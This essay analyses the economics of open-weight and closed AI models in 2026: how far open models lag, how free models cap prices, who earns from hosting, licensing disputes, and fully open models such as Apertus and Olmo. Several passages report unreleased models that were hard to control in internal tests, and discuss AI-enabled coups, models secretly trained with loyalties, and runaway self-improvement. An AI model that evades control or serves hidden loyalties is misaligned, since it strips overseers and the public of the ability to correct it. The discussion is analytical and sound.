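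Airbnb would still have its copy of Qwen if Alibaba stopped publishing its models, but customers of closed models have no such protection. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but until then Fable's customers had no copy to run.

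That copy would gradually fall behind newer models, but its users could update it. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more training, and Anysphere made Composer 2 from an earlier Kimi model. Anyone who holds K3's weights may try the same without paying for the initial training. They would still need a great deal of compute and skilled staff, so the large American companies that already have both are probably best placed to keep an abandoned Chinese model up to date.

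## How far open models trail, and what the gap is worth

An older model that anyone can run limits what a company can charge for a newer one, and how tight the limit is depends partly on the age gap between them. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind the closed frontier. By December 3, it was 93 days behind.

Both figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). He measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1. K3.1 Pro was still the best open model during November, so its lag grew by a day every day. Someone willing to rent the model could have used it from October 23,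 when it was 52 days behind.

A lag measured this way is different from the distance to the best current model. On December 3 the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody can know how long open models will take to reach that score until one does. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) gives an example from June. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then was nine points ahead.

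Raschka's scores come from the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm also publishes an Intelligence Index, but the tests in that one change between versions, which makes it a poor guide to progress over several years. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each test question as having a difficulty δ. In the simplest version, the chance that the model answers correctly is

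p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Models from different years have usually taken different tests, but if enough of the tests overlap, the formula can place all the models on one scale.

### Why other measures give four, six or eight months

Epoch AI also combines many tests into one score, but it averages the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and gets four months. This average can be much longer than the lag when a model is released. Suppose an open model is 64 days behind when it comes out and remains the best open model for 100 days, about as long as Moonshot took to follow K3 with K3.1 Pro. Its lag rises from 64 days to 164, for an average of 114, or nearly four months.

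Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these trials. This rule is generous to open models, and the average lag would be six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's.

Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time the experts needed. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the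 time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a larger gap, estimating that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, it looked only about two months behind.

CAISI's results help explain the difference. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a well-known maths contest, and V4 Pro scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on a set of graduate science questions. But on a private test that CAISI wrote, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train towards public tests more easily than private ones, sometimes without meaning to, because the public questions circulate online. Epoch AI gives this as a reason its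 own estimate may be too low.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of its release, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open model, average for January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Task lengths measured by METR | 4.4 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June 2026, on the Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, on CAISI's tests | About 6 months |
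| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |

One of the two figures for GLM-5.2 is almost twice the other, although both describe the same model in the same month. For someone deciding whether an open model can replace a closed one, the private tests are probably the better guide, because most real work doesn't resemble a published exam question.

### Where closed models lead by more

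The gap also varies with the kind of work. In Mozilla's September figures, Kimi K3 beat the closed models at building websites and nearly matched OpenAI's best model on command-line tasks, scoring 88.3 against 88.8. Cloutier and colleagues think that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

Closed models did better at professional work such as reports and analyses. Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which implies that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Closed models were also much better with very long documents. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%.

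Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, and six to seven months behind in hacking skills. The gap in a field that matters to a particular customer can therefore be nearly twice the four-month average.

### The forecast for December 3

In June 2026 the founder of Doubleword, a company that runs open models for businesses, predicted the day the gap would close. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows that open models' lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and extends the trend line to zero.

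On the forecast date, Raschka's count was 93. The forecast had some basis, though, because K3.1 Pro came within three points of the leader in Artificial Analysis' October tests before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

Dborin had not taken the date very seriously either. He repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months, a finding that has held up much better than his headline claim. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two on the coding index, but had grown moderately on most of the others. The shrinking gap on the main index largely reflected the drop in coding.

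### Would open models catch up in eleven months?

Mozilla's figures invite a similar extrapolation. By its estimate, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is then 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can handle tasks

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

times as long. If the best closed model has a horizon of 12 hours, the best open one manages about seven.

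Mozilla puts the doubling time for open models at 3.9 months. If that rate continued and closed models kept doubling every 5.5 months, open models would gain about 0.075 of a doubling on closed ones each month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5). They would close the gap of 0.8 doublings in about 11 months, around August 2027.

The same rates imply that the lag should be shrinking by about 12 days a month and was over nine months in September 2025. This does not fit Epoch AI's finding that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, which means the gap had grown slightly by the spring of 2026. METR's early tests fit better, since they showed that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were roughly level with the frontier of late 2024.

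Raschka's figures can suggest that open models are catching up quickly or hardly at all, depending on the starting point. The lag at release fell from 95 days for K3 in July 2026 to 64 days for K3.1 Pro in November, a drop of 31 days, compared with the roughly 41 that Mozilla's rates predict. But Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. The lag has therefore fallen by 66 days since R1, but by only seven in the more than two years since Llama 3.1.

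Cloutier and colleagues have a good explanation for this zigzag. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a leading lab found a new method and jumped ahead. Rivals then worked out what the lab had done, partly through distillation, and the gap closed until the next jump. With each new era, the time open models took to match the first closed model halved. Copying has become faster, but that doesn't mean open models will be level when the next era begins.

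The estimate of 3.9 months is also fragile. The newest open-weight model in METR's list of updates is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, so the trend is based on a few older models. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and that its results for the strongest models depend heavily on how the data are analyzed. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake that had inflated its estimates, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. If the leading closed model's horizon alone were overstated by that much, correcting it would cut the ratio from 1.74 to 1.39 and the lag from 4.4 months to 2.6.

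A rough conversion suggests that the gap may be larger than a factor of 1.74. Epoch AI's average gap was 8 points, and when it launched its index, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that rate still holds, closed models could handle tasks three times as long as open models can. For the next year, a lag of two to six months on public tests seems a safer expectation than parity.

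### How a free model limits prices

Even a model that is several months old can hold down the price of a new one. Suppose an open model reviews a contract for $2 and the result is worth $20 to a law firm, which therefore gains $18. A closed model does a slightly better job, worth $23. The firm will pay at most $5 for it, because at any higher price it would do better with the open model. In general,

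closed price ≤ open price + extra value of the closed model's work

When both models do a task well, the better one adds little value, so competition leaves most of the benefit with the customer. In Mozilla's price comparison, K3 was two points behind Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index in September, at 30% of the price. The price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 had fallen to about one-sixtieth of its earlier level in 45 months. A source quoted in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) argues that American labs see open-weight models as a serious threat, because their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby against them.

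If the open model cannot do the work at all, it no longer limits the price, and the closed developer can charge almost the full $23, or whatever a human lawyer would cost if that is less. It can charge that much only until an open model catches up, but a company that keeps adding abilities always has some that nobody else can offer, and it can charge a high price for those.

Customers paid Anthropic billions in the first half of 2026, when open models were about four months behind by Epoch AI's measure, so they were willing to pay for the lead. But Anthropic kept little of that money as profit because it spent most of it on compute and staff. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use but 4% of the revenue. Low prices are one of the benefits open models are supposed to bring, so this gap is weaker evidence of capture of AI's benefits than it seems.

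Some rewards go only to whoever is first. A company that finds a new drug can patent it, and a trader who spots a mispriced share can profit before others notice. A rival that gets an equally good model three months later misses these rewards. The developer of the leading model may then earn more by using it than by selling it, and cheap rival models would not limit those profits.

### Models that stay inside the company

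All of these lags are measured against models the public can use. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). That August the company disclosed another model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and producing data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains as a normal part of research, and said the improvement was smaller than the earlier jump to Mythos.

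The gap seems to have widened by November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. One unreleased version of Claude had just helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An open model that reaches the same level next spring will be too late to find the proof first, though it will be able to check it.

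The real lag also includes the time a lab used its model before releasing it. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for three months before release, for example, its staff would have had the model about five months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

Mills reports that employees at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. If the companies did this, the best public closed model would stay the same, and open models would overtake it within months. Every index would then show open models ahead, even though the labs' real lead could be longer than ever.

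Mills describes one version in which companies keep the models but sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefit, but the companies would choose which questions their best AI works on and who gets to ask them.

Safety is a serious reason to hold back a model that nobody can control, but a weaker reason for a company to keep using the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the company said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. But researchers at these companies told Mills they feared executives would put profits first.

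### When a few months could be decisive

A three-month lead is worth more when AI improves faster. If the leader's abilities double every d months, a lead of L months gives it 2^(L/d) times the abilities of a follower on the same path.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months | about 1.5 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

Doubling times might shorten like this if AI took over most of the work of improving AI. The lag between open and closed models could stay at the three months Raschka measures while the difference in ability became enormous. Some people worry that one developer would then be far enough ahead to overpower all its rivals and even governments.

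There are good reasons to doubt the bottom row. New models need experiments, and experiments need chips, which better software can't produce overnight. Open developers would also use AI to speed up their research. And a company whose AI could do tasks thousands of times as long would still depend on power stations, banks and courts that other people run. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) observes that American companies have far more resources than Chinese ones but still don't seem able to widen their lead. That comparison concerns released models, though, and self-improvement would show up first in unreleased ones.

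A much smaller lead could be enough for someone who already holds an important position. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove that check. They worry especially about a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems, AI loyal to one leader, and loyalties secretly trained into a model.

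Open models help most against one party's exclusive access to capable AI, because a legislature or newspaper with its own capable AI is harder to outmanoeuvre. They would do less to counter an army whose AI obeys only the president. Publishing a model's weights may not reveal a secret loyalty, since researchers can't reliably determine a model's aims from its weights. Everyone who downloaded the model would also get the loyalty.

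Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues for spreading AI's power early. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he recalls the 1970s hobbyists who wanted small, cheap computers to replace the mainframes of IBM and the military, and whose movement led to the Apple II. He admits that AI is instead moving towards larger systems in larger data centres, and that the few who can afford them might capture all the economic value. He calls concentration a possible "default path" but thinks people and legislators can still choose another.

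Barak argues mainly against the idea that a careful company, a government or a well-behaved AI should take charge first and share power later. He compares this to revolutions that promised freedom and produced dictatorships. He writes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", and he counts the AI itself as a party. He accepts that the dangers are real, but points out that Soviet spies and terrorists were real too, and that Americans later regretted some of the liberties they gave up to fight them.

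This is a strong argument against trusting any single owner, but it doesn't show that open models would be enough to prevent one from emerging. His example, checks and balances, works only if each side has enough power to resist the others. At today's pace, a public model three months old could help a court or a regulator scrutinise a leading lab. If abilities doubled every week, such a model would be nearly useless for that, and the regulator would need access to the lab's unreleased models.

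## Who earns money when the model is free

Free models limit what closed developers can charge, but most people who use a free model still have to pay somebody to run it. That money goes to the companies that own the chips, data centres and software around the model, and the model's developer may get none of it.

### Where $100 goes

Suppose a start-up sells an app that checks contracts, and pays a hosting company $100 to run an open-weight model with a permissive licence. The host rents chips from a cloud company, which bought them from a chip maker and pays an electricity supplier to power them.

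If the host keeps $20 and spends the other $80 on chips at $2.50 an hour, the price used earlier for training, it gets 32 chip-hours. The hardware costs about 91 cents per chip-hour if each chip, with its share of the server, costs $40,000 and lasts five years. Electricity adds about 10 cents if the chip and its cooling draw 1.3 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Recipient | Amount | What it covers |
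|---|---|---|
| Host | $20 | Software, staff and profit |
| Cloud company | $48 | Buildings, networks, loans, idle chips and profit |
| Chip and server makers | $29 | Hardware |
| Electricity supplier | $3 | Power for the chips and cooling |
| Model's developer | $0 | |

The actual split varies, and some hosts own their chips. But on any plausible figures, a small share of the money goes to electricity and a large share goes to the hardware and data centre.

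The start-up may do better than any of them. If its customers pay $300 for the work, it has $200 left for staff and profit. It pays another $5.50 if it buys through OpenRouter, which adds 5.5% to the hosts' prices. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, expect applications to capture a large part of AI's value. But rivals can build on the same free model, so the start-up can charge $300 only if it has something they lack, such as its own data or a good reputation among lawyers.

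Large companies are paying a lot for services that connect users to free models. Stripe, a payments company, bought OpenRouter for $7.5 billion in August 2026, according to Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. The next month Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at 86 times revenue, which implies annual revenue of only about $150 million. Nvidia probably cares less about that revenue than about selling chips, which every open model needs. Its chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that the site will support every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to use it.

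### What it takes to run a large model

Meta's Muse Spark Open needs 816 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, at one byte per parameter. It uses only about a twentieth of its weights for each token, which makes it faster, but all of them must stay in memory, according to *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026).

Each active conversation needs extra memory to store a record of its text so far. Owen (2026), citing the chip maker Cerebras, reports in *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips* that memory therefore limits how many requests a machine can handle at once.

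Eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each would hold the model and leave 312 gigabytes for conversations. At $2.50 an hour per chip, they cost $20 an hour whether or not anyone uses them.

cost per million tokens = cost per hour ÷ millions of tokens per hour

A single user who receives 50 tokens a second gets 180,000 an hour, at a cost of $111 per million. If the same chips produce 2,000 tokens a second for many users at once, the cost falls to $2.78 per million. These speeds are assumptions, but sharing chips generally lowers the cost per token. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) explains that a machine has to read billions of weights from memory to produce each token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A host can read the weights once and use them for many customers' tokens.

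This favors hosts with many customers. A hospital that runs the model privately pays for its hardware even when it is idle, though it may accept that cost to keep patient records on site. Many companies are still large enough to compete. Nagle and Yue counted 16 hosts for DeepSeek-V3, compared with two for the closed GPT-5.

### Falling prices

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) documents a roughly 600-fold fall in the price of tokens between 2020 and 2026. Most of the recent savings came from switching to new models, so a business that stayed with an old one gained little. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed 358 model versions from 41 developers on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The price of a given level of ability fell by 71% a year. But developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and the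 average price of existing models, weighted by use, rose by about 11% a year.

Closed developers also released many of the cheaper models, and these figures don't separate the contribution of those models from that of open ones. Nagle and Yue come closer to measuring what open models are worth to users. In the summer of 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, and open models cost $0.23. Yet from May to September, open models accounted for only about a fifth of the tokens and 4% of the revenue.

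Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could have saved by switching.

1. For each closed model, in each of 14 weeks, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less.
2. If they found one, they moved all of the closed model's usage to it and calculated the saving. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing among suitable open models.
3. The median saving was 70.6% of the $49 million that customers had spent. Applied to an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025, that comes to $24.8 billion.

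The last step requires a lot of extrapolation, because OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less. Benchmarks leave out reliability, data protection and trust, which Nagle and Yue accept customers may have been paying for. The estimate also holds prices fixed, but if everyone had switched at once, hosts might have run out of chips. The saving would have come out of closed developers' revenue, which pays for much of their research.

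Nagle and Yue also estimated that existing users of open models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more for closed ones. That is a better guide to what users had actually gained by 2025, though it leaves out any price cuts that open models forced on closed developers.

Customers have switched in large numbers since then. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of tokens at Vercel, which also routes requests to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts their share on OpenRouter at 69.1% in a later snapshot. Both services attract developers who can change models easily, so the wider market has probably moved less.

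### Why open models reach production less often

In May 2026 SlashData, a research firm, and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had one running in a live product or system, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

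Poor performance does not seem to be the main reason. In Mozilla's breakdown of the obstacles, 17% of developers said open models weren't good enough. More mentioned security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) or difficult deployment (23%).

Among 954 professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, but for open models it rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData concludes that companies can't solve the problem by spending more and need better tools. That is plausible, but large companies may also have existing contracts with closed suppliers, or lawyers who object to Chinese models. The survey also doesn't show how many developers chose open models for experiments they never meant to launch.

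Because of these difficulties, a hosting company that handles security and maintenance can charge well above the cost of the chips and still save its customers money.

### Different results from the same model

Customers often can't tell which host offers good value. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models at competing hosts, in three rounds over 43 days. For the same model and task, prices differed by a factor of up to 8.8. Expensive hosts were usually faster, but price was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a median correlation of 0.05.

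In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host's accuracy was more than five percentage points below the best host's. One host's copy of Llama 3.3 scored almost normally on knowledge questions but very poorly on multi-step problems. Hosts can save money by storing the weights less precisely, and a customer who sees only the model's name may not notice the difference.

Customers can save money by testing hosts. The cheapest host with nearly the best accuracy typically charged half as much as the most expensive one. A company that spends millions on AI can afford to run such tests every month, but a small one will probably choose by price or reputation.

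### Concentration among developers and suppliers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Three companies with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market give 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800, and a monopoly gives 10,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that the index for the market in running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is roughly the change from two equal competitors to five.

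The makers of open models have also become more varied. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022, but lost much of that share to volunteers, online groups and, later, Chinese companies. Among models created in the last year of the data, a community that repackages other people's models for home computers had the most downloads (16.4%), followed by DeepSeek (9.6%). Longpre and colleagues think DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen may be starting a new period of concentration.

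Download counts are a poor guide to who profits, because thousands of developers can publish models that all run on one company's chips. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that even a fully open model does little to spread power while a few firms own the compute for training and running it. Openness can strengthen those firms, because outsiders improve their software for free and new users become customers for their clouds. Foster (2025) shares much of this criticism in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* but still expects competition between leading firms to spread useful knowledge to others.

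Companies also play a growing role in the software people use to run models at home. Lee, Li and Widder studied llama.cpp, a free program for running models on one's own computer, by examining 7,681 accepted changes to its code up to March 2026. Individual volunteers made about 65% of the changes in the early months but only about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team did more. About 800 changes were for supporting Nvidia's chips, nearly twice as many as for Apple's. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will employ the people who maintain the main alternative to renting its chips in a data centre.

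This is better evidence of dependence than of capture. The companies' contributions also made llama.cpp work on 17 kinds of hardware, including chips from Apple, Intel and Huawei, which gives people alternatives to Nvidia. Anyone who disliked Nvidia's decisions could copy the code and keep developing it without Nvidia, though they would need enough skilled programmers.

Compute suppliers seem to be in a more secure position than model developers. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks, mostly to rivals' newer models. A cloud company can run those newer models on the same machines.

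### Elastic and Amazon

The same thing happened with ordinary open-source software. The company Elastic developed Elasticsearch, a program that websites use to search their data, and published it under the Apache 2.0 licence. It earned money from support, extra features and its own hosted version. In 2015 Amazon began selling Elasticsearch as a service on its cloud, as the licence allowed. Amazon already had the data centres and many business customers, so it could profit from a program that Elastic had paid to develop.

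In January 2021 Elastic moved new versions of Elasticsearch to licences designed to stop cloud companies from selling it as a hosted service. Amazon took the last version under the old licence and developed it into OpenSearch. Elastic's revenue still more than doubled over the next four years, but the new licences did not give it a share of what Amazon earned from OpenSearch. Users kept a free program, and much of the profit from hosting it went to Amazon, which had the data centres and the customers.

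A developer of AI models has somewhat more bargaining power than Elastic did. Amazon could keep OpenSearch up to date by paying programmers, but keeping a model close to the frontier also requires an enormous amount of compute. A cloud company may therefore agree to pay a developer for its next model, though it can often offer its customers another open model instead.

### Asking hosts for a share

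Moonshot AI has sought up to 30% of what the largest American cloud companies would earn from Kimi K3, and has already signed revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller cloud companies, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*.

How the parties define revenue matters as much as Moonshot's percentage of it. 中国新闻周刊's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026) gives the example of a customer who spends $100 on K3 through Amazon. Moonshot would get $30 if its 30% came out of the whole payment. If Amazon could first subtract, say, $70 for chips and other running costs, Moonshot would get $9. Amazon could also accept a small profit on K3 itself, because customers who come for the model may also buy storage, databases and security.

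More than ten hosts offer K3. Their costs differ, yet most charge close to Moonshot's launch price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The older open models that He and colleagues tested varied far more in price. 腾讯科技 found no evidence that Moonshot sets its partners' prices. Few hosts may have enough spare chips for so large a model, which could keep prices up, as could the fees that some hosts owe Moonshot.

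虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) reports that two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and MiniMax, have also put revenue limits in the licences of their best models. DeepSeek kept the permissive MIT licence for V4 Pro but raised the price of its own service. Mozilla puts the increase for output at between 2.3 and 4.6 times. Customers who object to the increase can look for another host, which owes DeepSeek nothing.

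Developers have good reason to look for such income. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half its costs to a developer. The developer has to recover the rest later, and may well tighten its terms if it doesn't.

### The openness trap

Governments could require developers to be more open, but *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this might backfire. The paper models two periods. In the first, an established developer sets a fee for using its AI model and decides how much technical information to publish. Another company, the deployer, pays the fee and adapts the AI model for its customers. In the second, a rival developer appears, and the deployer may switch to it.

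The published information makes both models easier to adapt. But the deployer learns from experience how to get good results from the first model, which gives it a reason to keep using that model. The developer's best strategy depends on how much the deployer learns this way.

| Learning | Strategy | Fee | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | "Harvest": earn as much as possible before the deployer leaves | High | Full |
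| Stronger | "Defend": publish less, so that switching is harder | High | Restricted |
| Very strong | "Dominate": charge little at first, so that the deployer comes to rely on the model | Low | Partial |

Now suppose the law requires full openness. A developer that would have chosen "Dominate" can no longer expect to keep the deployer, so it switches to "Harvest" and raises its fee at once. For example, full openness might save the deployer $2 per unit of use while the fee goes up by $5. The deployer then does less to adapt the model, and its customers get a worse product. The customers benefit later because the rival's model is easier to adapt. If the early loss is greater than the later gain, the law has made people worse off, an outcome Xu and colleagues call an openness trap.

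The deployer can escape the trap if it can take its experience to the rival's model. This seems realistic for many companies, since an OpenRouter customer can switch models by editing one line of code, but heavily customised systems are harder to move.

The argument also depends on the developer still being able to charge any fee it likes after opening its model. If the law required it to publish the weights under a permissive licence, competing hosts would undercut a high fee. The trap is therefore a good argument against making developers reveal technical details while they keep control of access, but a weak one against making them release weights under such a licence.

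### When competition helps users

Users gain most from a permissively licensed model that many hosts can run. No host can charge much more than its costs for long, provided customers can check its quality and switch to another. Users gain less from a very large model whose licence requires a share of revenue, because fewer hosts can offer it and each has to recover the fee. The maker of an application may also keep the saving. Someone who pays monthly for a contract checker won't necessarily pay less when its maker moves to a cheaper model.

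A shortage of chips can push prices well above cost even when the model's licence is free and hosts compete. Suppose it costs a host $2 to run a task. With plenty of chips, competition keeps the price not far above $2. If demand then doubles and nobody can add capacity for a year, the price may rise to $5 before enough customers drop out. Most of the extra $3 goes to whoever owns the chips, because cloud companies can raise the rent they charge hosts.

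Such shortages are likely to recur while demand for AI grows faster than the capacity to run it, as Epoch AI estimates it does. High profits should attract more chip makers and data centres, but adding them takes years. Until then, extra capacity and easier switching between clouds would probably help users more than another free model that needs the same chips.

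## Apertus and Olmo: models built as public goods

Meta, Moonshot AI and Alibaba publish weights but keep their training data and much of their training process private. Two research groups with no commercial model to protect publish nearly everything. Swiss public institutions make Apertus, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, makes Olmo. The largest models in both families score 89 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, while the least open models score 6.

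The best-known forerunner of Apertus and Olmo is BLOOM, which a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers released in 2022. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French state provided a supercomputer. The model had 176 billion parameters and could write in 46 human languages, at a time when most large models were closed and mainly English. But the organisers had planned the project as a workshop lasting about a year, and nobody had the job of training a successor. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus and Ai2, which develops Olmo, employ people who can keep improving a model after its release.

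### Two fully open models

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, build Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They first released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. CSCS granted the project time on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia chips (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). The larger model's main training run took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $15 million at the rate of $2.50 per chip-hour used earlier. Repeating it with the usual interruptions would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips and cost around $22 million. Neither estimate includes experiments or salaries.

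CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on July 24, 2026. It accepts images and audio as well as text, and it can reason in writing before it answers. Version 2.0 is due in 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

Ai2 began its Olmo series in 2024. *OLMo* (2024) contrasts the first model with earlier releases that consisted only of weights and the code for running them. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) write in *Olmo 3* that the release covers "every stage, checkpoint, data point, and dependency" behind the models. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training.

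The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* lists the main text collection for the 32-billion-parameter model, which contains about 5.5 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, the run needed about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Ai2 then made Olmo 3.1 with another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, according to Data Phoenix. At $2.50 per chip-hour, this additional training would cost only about $280,000.

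| | Apertus | Olmo |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Swiss public institutions | Paul Allen's estate and foundation, the US National Science Foundation, Nvidia |
| Largest model | 70 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Initial training text | 15 trillion tokens | About 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Operations in the main run | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, with a use policy | Apache 2.0 |
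| Latest full-size version | 1.5, July 2026 | 3.1, December 2025 |

The Swiss team trained Apertus only on openly available material. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away. If a site had blocked AI programs this way by January 2025, the team removed its text, even from copies that others had made before the block. The team also filtered out personal details and toxic passages, and it dropped examples without a permissive licence from the later stage of training, which turns the model into an assistant. Ai2 publishes Olmo's training collections online, so people can look through the text.

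Even Apertus may not fully meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Anyone who downloads version 1.5 from Hugging Face must accept a use policy and share an email address, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*. A binding policy that prohibited some purposes would violate the definition, as Meta's policy for Muse Spark Open does.

### What the full recipe makes possible

The Swiss team used a technique called Goldfish loss to stop Apertus from memorising and reciting passages of its training data. During training, a formula applied to the previous 50 tokens determines whether the next one is skipped when the model's predictions are graded. The same tokens are skipped each time a passage appears, so the model never learns to predict them there and should make mistakes when reciting the passage.

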